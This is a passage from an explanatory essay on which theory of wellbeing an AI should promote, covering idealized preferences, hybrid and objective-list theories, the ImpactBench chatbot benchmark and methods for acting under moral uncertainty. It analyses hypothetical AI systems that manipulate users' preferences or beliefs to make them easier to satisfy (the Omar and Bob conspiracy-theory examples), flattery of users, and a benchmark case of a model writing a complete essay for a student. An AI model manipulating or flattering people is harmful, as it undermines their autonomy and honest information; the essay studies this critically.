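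No one has a dataset of fully informed people, so an AI would have to infer what such people would want. It could start from someone's choices and statements, correct for known biases, and predict what they would say after learning the relevant facts. Developers could test a few predictions by telling people the facts, but they could not test whether someone would want something quite different after understanding everything, the kind of prediction they would most need to check.

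The textbook's most appealing use of the idea is an "AI ideal advisor". Suppose you hate exploitation but don't know that some of your groceries come from companies that exploit their workers. An advisor with information about the supply chains could tell you. It would favour no brand or country unless you asked it to, and would apply the same moral principles every time. Since you already care about exploitation, the advisor would only supply facts.

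In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more ambitious proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought better and had developed further together, then act on the wishes that converge. People can ignore an advisor that has misjudged them, but they would find it much harder to escape a powerful AI that was already acting on a mistaken view of what humanity would want.

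The textbook gives the example of someone who mainly listens to country music, but whose idealized preference is for opera. They are miserable when they go to the opera, so it is hard to believe that going is good for them. One solution, which the philosopher Peter Railton suggested in the 1980s, is to ask what the informed person would want their actual, less informed self to have. The informed self would know about the misery and might recommend country music. But if that recommendation depends on what the actual person enjoys, a hedonist will ask why the AI needed to consider the informed self's wishes at all.

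The man who would rather count blades of grass poses a different problem, because he already knows what else he could do. If his preference survives idealization, an AI that serves idealized preferences should help him count. Someone who finds this absurd may decide that preferences matter only when they aim at something worthwhile, which is a step toward objective goods. The textbook also gives the reply that dismissing another person's aims as worthless is elitist. That reply is stronger if the man is happy, as the textbook supposes, but then a hedonist would approve of the counting too.

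There may also be no single answer to what someone would want if informed. A person who learned about factory farming before learning to cook might end up with different tastes from one who learned in the opposite order. An AI that can choose the order could therefore partly determine what the person ends up wanting.

### Changing what people want

The most serious objection to preference satisfaction as a goal is that an AI that talks to someone every day can change their preferences as well as learn them. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, it doesn't matter how one came to want it, so an AI that manipulates someone into a new preference and then satisfies it has done them good. The textbook accepts that this follows from the theory, under which it makes no sense to say that people might prefer what is bad for them.

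Parfit imagines an addict who gets a free dose every morning but still wishes not to be an addict. A skilled manipulator could remove that wish too, and then none of the addict's preferences would count against the drug.

Suppose that Omar wants to finish a novel. The preference has strength 10, and with an AI's help he has a 40% chance of succeeding. The AI could instead make him want to watch easy videos, also with strength 10, and it has a 95% chance of satisfying that. Counting an unsatisfied preference as zero, the expected values are:

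| What the AI does | Judged by Omar's initial preferences | Judged by his final preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with the novel | 10 × 0.40 = 4 | 10 × 0.40 = 4 |
| Makes him want videos | 0 | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 |

An AI that maximised the satisfaction of his final preferences would choose the videos. This could happen without malice, because some wants are easier to satisfy than others.

Some philosophers think that satisfying a new desire adds nothing to a life and that only frustrated desires count, as losses. On this view, an AI would still have reason to change what Omar wants instead of helping him write. Helping him write leaves a 60% chance that a desire of strength 10 will be frustrated, an expected loss of 6. Changing what he wants reduces that chance to 5% and the expected loss to 0.5.

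Judging by initial preferences protects the novel, but it also protects everything else Omar wanted when the AI arrived, even though most people hope to outgrow some of what they want now. If a writing course would teach him to love short stories more than novels, the AI would get no credit for helping him with the stories and might have reason to keep him away from the course.

Carroll and colleagues extend the problem to a series of decisions. They write $\theta_t$ for a person's state of mind at time $t$, including their preferences and beliefs, and $R_{\theta}$ for how someone in state $\theta$ would rate what happens. With actions $a_t$ at times 0 to $H-1$, and leaving out the surrounding circumstances for brevity, an AI could maximise any of these:

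$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(a_t), \qquad U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t), \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(a_t)$$

In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. Bob rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. Under the real-time objective, three theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI should convert him if it has at least three steps. Under the final objective, the AI should show him even one, because the converted Bob approves of it in retrospect. Under the initial objective, the AI leaves Bob alone. But if he already believed in conspiracies when the AI learned his preferences, it would pull him back whenever he began to doubt them.

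Serving people's initial preferences can also lead them into lives they hate. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would get him writing poetry and keep him at it, even though he would rate every step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each one either risks rewarding influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use. One of the most cautious allows only policies that every reachable version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI, which in Bob's case means doing nothing. Coherent extrapolated volition belongs to a more permissive type, which treats one set of preferences as the correct one. That could work if the right set were chosen, but it can't be identified from the mathematics alone. If the conspiracy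 theories in Bob's case were replaced with a course that he dreads and later values, the influence would look welcome, even though all the numbers would be the same.

Parfit responds to the drug example by counting only global preferences. This helps Omar, because finishing a novel matters to how he wants his life to go, while wanting a video is mostly about tonight. But an AI could change his global preferences too. The textbook mentions cults that brainwash members into preferring suicide, which is a highly global preference.

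A preference theorist could instead count Omar's new preference only if he would keep it after learning how he got it. This deals well with tricks that depend on secrecy, such as a list of options that looks complete but leaves out the one the AI doesn't want him to choose. It also helps Bob, if the theories are false and he would see this once he was well informed. But liking easy videos involves no false belief, so Omar could learn exactly what the AI had done and still prefer them.

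Both answers treat manipulation as bad only when it leaves people with the wrong preferences. An example in the textbook suggests otherwise. A doctor lies to a patient, telling him he will probably die soon unless he loses weight. The patient loses the weight, becomes healthier, and might even be grateful if he learned of the lie. Many people would still think the doctor wronged him by taking the decision out of his hands. Preference theorists can agree by treating autonomy as a moral limit on how anyone, including an AI, may satisfy preferences. But if they say that losing autonomy made the patient's life worse whether or not he minded, they have accepted an objective good.

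Any such limit has to leave room for people to change. Omar might ask an AI to help him lose his taste for videos, and a student who signs up for a music course hopes to come away with new tastes. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people express preferences about how their preferences change, though their own equations don't explicitly include this. An AI could then influence people in ways they had asked for, but couldn't change Omar's interest in his novel without his asking. This works less well for changes that people can't picture in advance, such as becoming a parent. It also requires that the AI hasn't influenced people's consent, and an AI that could make Omar want videos could probably make him ask for the change first.

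## Can an AI promote objective goods when people disagree about them?

An AI that promoted objective goods would gain nothing by changing what Omar wants. A finished novel is an achievement whether or not he still cares about it, and a taste for easy videos does not make them more worthwhile. The AI would also have reason not to wirehead Nora, since electrodes would give her pleasure but no friends, knowledge or achievements.

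Whether that is enough to stop an AI from using electrodes depends on how builders combine the goods. Suppose they add up pleasure, friendship and knowledge with equal weights, and Nora has 6 units of each. Her life scores 18. With electrodes she might have 30 units of pleasure and nothing else, so an AI that maximised the sum would still use them. Multiplying the goods avoids this, because her present life scores 216 and the electrodes score 0, but a contented hermit with no friends would also score 0. The builders could instead add the goods but stop counting pleasure after 10 units. The electrodes would then score only 10, although a hedonist will object that pleasure beyond the limit is still good for her.

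An AI that promotes objective goods might still manipulate Omar. It has no reason to give him desires that are easy to satisfy, but it might frighten him into finishing the novel. If autonomy is on the list of goods, as the textbook suggests, frightening him would make him worse off in one way. But if autonomy is only one good among several, a large enough achievement could outweigh that loss. Builders who wanted to rule this out would have to treat autonomy as a limit on what the AI may do.

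### Who writes the list?

Experts' lists of objective goods overlap but differ. The psychologist Martin Seligman proposes positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The research that *Positive Alignment* draws on includes physical health and virtue, but not accomplishment. The textbook's examples include knowledge and aesthetic experience, which are on neither of the other lists.

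Perfectionists, such as the philosopher Thomas Hurka, try to derive the list of objective goods from a single principle: a thing is good for people if it perfects human nature. If acquiring knowledge is part of human nature, knowledge belongs on the list. But people are also naturally inclined to gossip and take revenge, so someone has to decide which parts of human nature to perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that only reflective judgement can settle what belongs on the list, and points out that hedonists and desire theorists rely on such judgement too. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it is less helpful to an engineer, who would need a separate judgement about each good on the list and how much weight to give it.

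Builders make some of these judgements even when they intend only to prevent harm. *Positive Alignment* observes that a chatbot that refuses to help build a bomb may still help someone run a factory farm more efficiently. The paper also warns against training data that reflect only "the median view of AI researchers in San Francisco".

If an AI's builders leave a good off their list, a strong AI could harm it more than a weak one. Suppose they list knowledge, friendship and achievement but forget play. A chatbot that makes an occasional suggestion will do little damage, because a user who likes cards will play anyway. A very persuasive system that plans the user's whole week could replace every game with something on the list. Since it gives play no weight, even a tiny gain in Spanish vocabulary would justify giving up an evening of cards. Aristotle thought that an account of the good life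 should include everything that makes life better. Builders are unlikely to manage that, so people need to be able to reject the AI's plans and correct its list.

### Is a list of goods elitist?

Many people would find it condescending to tell someone who doesn't care for art that their life is therefore deficient. This is the elitism objection, and it seems stronger when a company builds that judgement into a product that millions of people use.

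A defender can accept the charge of elitism, since an elitist theory could still be true. The theory also doesn't require anyone to interfere, so a chatbot could regard art as good for Nora and never mention it. That would protect her from nagging, but she might still object to a theory that implies she is missing something when she feels she isn't.

The textbook offers another reply, that the goods on the list benefit people only if they enjoy them. This answers the objection but gives up the claim that goods benefit people whether or not they enjoy them. Philosophers call the result a hybrid theory. We can write it by adding a term to the weighted sum:

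$$W = \sum_k w_k g_k e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is 1 if the person enjoys good $k$ and 0 if not. Art would then add nothing to the wellbeing of someone who does not enjoy it.

The hybrid theory has trouble with depression. If Nora became too depressed to enjoy seeing her friends, their friendship would stop benefiting her, and an AI would have reason to protect it only because she might enjoy it again. Some philosophers require only that a person would welcome the good if they were rational and informed. The friendship would then still count as good for Nora, but the AI would again face the difficulty of working out idealized preferences.

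Under a hybrid theory, an AI can also improve a life in two ways, by supplying goods or by making people enjoy the ones they have. If an electrode gave Omar pleasure whenever he read a classic, he would have both real knowledge and real enjoyment. The AI's builders could object only if they cared how the enjoyment came about, or at least whether he had agreed to the electrode.

### Does the variety of goods survive?

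The textbook raises the concern that requiring enjoyment and autonomy leaves little of the list. If nothing benefits people unless they enjoy it and choose it freely, perhaps enjoyment and free choice are the only goods.

That does not follow, because a necessary condition for a benefit need not be the whole benefit. Suppose Ana joins an astronomy club and Ben joins an astrology club. Both chose freely and enjoy their evenings equally, but Ana learns how stars form, while Ben comes to believe, falsely, that Saturn is holding back his career. On the hybrid theory, Ana's life is going better because she has more knowledge. A hedonist who looked only at those evenings would say the two lives are going equally well.

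In the hybrid theory, knowledge can make one person better off than another even when the other has more pleasure, not only when their pleasure is equal. Suppose Ana has 3 units of pleasure and 4 of knowledge, while Ben has 5 units of pleasure and no knowledge. If both goods have equal weight, Ana scores 7 and Ben scores 5. The textbook's worry would be justified if a good counted only when it was the most enjoyable option, but in the hybrid theory people only have to enjoy it.

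A hedonist can still deny that Ana is better off. The disagreement is then about whether contact with reality matters in itself, as it was with the experience machine.

### Leaving the choice to users

Supporters of the capability approach, which has influenced the Human Development Index, try to respect people's choices by promoting what they are able to do. They distinguish functionings, such as being healthy or having close relationships, from capabilities, which are people's abilities to choose and achieve the functionings they value. Nora and a neighbour might both spend every evening alone, but the neighbour has friends nearby and likes solitude, while Nora knows nobody. An AI could find Nora a choir, check the bus times and let her decide whether to go. Someone would still have to decide which abilities matter, since an AI could give her many options she has no use for.

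*Positive Alignment*, whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, leaves more to the user. It declines to choose among the theories of wellbeing and proposes that AI should support flourishing in a "user-authored" way. It compares the AI's role to that of a doctor or lawyer, whom clients consult for better judgement than their own while keeping the final say. Some users might choose a system that only follows instructions, and others one that encourages their long-term development. The paper rejects both paternalism and satisfying preferences regardless of whether they are appropriate.

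This comes close to a preference theory that gives priority to people's higher-order goals. If Nora chooses a chatbot that challenges her, it can refuse to flatter her tonight, even if she wants it to, because she authorised it to. If she chooses one that flatters her, the builders can let her have it, but then her preferences determine what the chatbot does, whatever is objectively good for her. Otherwise they must overrule her, which requires a view about which preferences are appropriate that comes from somewhere other than Nora.

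The proposal does differ from a preference theory if the builders treat user choice as a rule about who decides. They could believe that flattery is bad for Nora and still think the decision is hers. But then they have a theory of wellbeing, and it will probably affect which chatbot they offer by default and how they describe the alternatives.

### Scoring chatbots against a long list

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots against 809 metrics in areas such as learning, health, relationships and privacy. Each metric describes something a chatbot might do and classes it as desirable or harmful. The researchers drew the metrics from 26 benchmarks, some submitted by outside experts. For each metric, a language model played a user in six scenarios, half of them with a teenager, and talked to each of ten current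 models for up to six turns. Another model judged the resulting 48,540 conversations.

The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for that. They did worst on learning, at 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline for a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's own ideas. When the student pressed, it supplied the thesis, the outline and a complete essay that it called "ready to paste in". The student got what they asked for and was probably relieved, so counting the conversation as a failure requires something like an objective list. A preference theorist could call it a failure only by appealing to some other preference, such as a wish to become a psychologist.

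These percentages come from tests in which simulated users pushed the chatbots to fail, so they don't show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. They also describe only what the models did, since no one measured whether a person learned less. Outside experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but on four metrics that several experts rated, pairs of experts gave the same verdict only 44% to 73% of the time. They agreed least about whether a chatbot had supported learning. So people who accept that learning is good for a student may still disagree about whether a particular conversation promoted it.

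The weights are also contentious. The main results count every conversation equally, so a good matters more if researchers have written more tests for it. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues weighted the 26 benchmarks equally instead, the order of the models stayed the same on desirable behaviour but changed on avoiding harm. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from fourth to second, swapping places with GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-5.6 Terra was first and DeepSeek V4 Flash last either way, so the choice of weights matters most for models that are already close. The choice can matter more to a user who cares most about one good. For example, GLM-5.2 came ninth out of ten on desirable behaviour overall, but first on the desirable behaviours in a benchmark of support for creativity.

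MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* explains that the project imposes no single weighting and names no best model. Readers can look up the areas they care about. Yet the project's "AI Nutrition Label" gives each model an overall grade, such as B− for Luna and C+ for Sonnet, and calculating that grade requires choosing weights.

Developers can avoid some of these choices by giving a chatbot moral rules that don't depend on a theory of wellbeing. Anthropic trains its models using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values it wants them to have. The January 2026 version describes a model that is very helpful but also honest and considerate. Its summary puts honesty under "broadly ethical" and lists "genuinely helpful" separately. A chatbot that followed this could refuse to flatter Nora because flattery is dishonest, without deciding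 whether flattery would make her life worse. But honesty doesn't settle how much help to give. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to invent citations for the student's paper but still wrote the essay.

### Acting without knowing which theory is right

Builders may never agree on a theory of wellbeing, but their chatbot still has to answer users. The textbook describes three ways to act under moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral theory or theory of wellbeing is correct. Suppose Nora has quarrelled with her sister and asks the chatbot to confirm that she was right, when she was partly to blame. The chatbot can agree with her or challenge her. In the experiment on relationship advice, people enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more but felt they learned more from the challenging one, so theories of wellbeing could plausibly conflict here.

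Suppose the builders assign each theory a credence, the probability that it is true, and a value for each reply. All the numbers are invented.

| Reply | Hedonism (40%) | Preferences (35%) | Objective goods (25%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | +2 | +1 | −10 | −1.35 |
| Challenge | −1 | −1 | +6 | 0.75 |

The simplest method, which the textbook calls My Favorite Theory, is to follow the most likely theory. Hedonism has the highest credence, so the chatbot agrees with Nora. This method ignores how much is at stake if hedonism is false. The result also depends on how finely the builders divide the theories. If they split hedonism into Bentham's version and Mill's, with 20% each, and split preference satisfaction into two versions with 17.5% each, objective goods becomes the most likely theory at 25%. The chatbot would then challenge Nora, although nobody had become more confident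 in objective goods.

Maximizing expected choice-worthiness takes the stakes into account. Choice-worthiness is how good an option is according to a theory, and the builders average it across theories, weighted by credence:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{Agree:}\quad & 0.40(2) + 0.35(1) + 0.25(-10) = -1.35 \\ \text{Challenge:}\quad & 0.40(-1) + 0.35(-1) + 0.25(6) = 0.75 \end{aligned}$$

The chatbot now challenges her, even though the builders think there is a 75% chance that agreeing is better. Splitting theories into versions that give the same values does not change this result.

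But the result depends on the scale for objective goods. If the builders divide that column by ten, agreeing scores 0.9 and challenging −0.6, so the chatbot agrees. Shrinking the column to anything less than 47.5% of its original size reverses the result. The new numbers represent the objective goods theory just as well, because challenging is still better than agreeing and the gaps between options keep the same proportions. The rescaling changes how much one unit of objective goods is worth in units of pleasure, and none of the theories includes an exchange rate.

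Builders could try to find a rate by using something all three theories count as bad, such as an evening of toothache, as the unit. But that assumes the toothache is equally bad under each theory. For a hedonist its badness is all pain, while an objective goods theorist might think pain matters much less than deception. Builders could instead rescale each theory so that its best and worst options are one unit apart. With only two options, this turns the calculation into a vote weighted by credence, and agreeing wins by 0.75 to 0.25. Rescaling also discards the objective goods theorist's claim that this decision matters a lot.

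Theories with absolute rules are even harder to include in an average. If deceiving Nora is infinitely bad under one theory, even a 0.01% credence in that theory would outweigh everything else. Other theories only rank actions, without measuring how much better one is than another, so they provide no numbers to average.

The third method is a moral parliament, in which imagined delegates for each theory negotiate and then vote. Here hedonism would have 40 delegates, preference satisfaction 35 and objective goods 25. Under majority rule, hedonists and preference theorists would win every time. Philosophers therefore recommend proportional chances voting, in which each option's probability of winning equals its share of the vote. Without bargaining, the chatbot would have a 75% chance of agreeing and a 25% chance of challenging. Dividing the objective goods column by ten would not change these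 odds, because every delegate would still vote the same way.

The risk of losing gives delegates a reason to bargain. Suppose someone proposes that the chatbot sympathise with Nora and then ask how her sister would describe the quarrel. Hedonists value this at 1.5, preference theorists at 1 and objective goods theorists at 3. Without a compromise, the hedonists can expect 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25. By the same calculation, preference theorists can expect 0.5 and objective goods theorists −6. All three groups do better with the compromise. Each delegate compares the options only on their own scale, so the parliament doesn't have to decide how much knowledge a given amount of pleasure is worth.

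It does need someone to predict what the delegates would accept, and people tend to imagine negotiations ending the way they hoped. The textbook suggests training AI systems to play the delegates and keeping transcripts for people to inspect, but those systems might misunderstand the theories they represent. If the delegates reach no compromise, chance voting also works badly for a chatbot, because Nora could ask the same question again in a new conversation. If the chatbot drew lots each time, she would have a 94% chance of being told she was right at least once in two tries.
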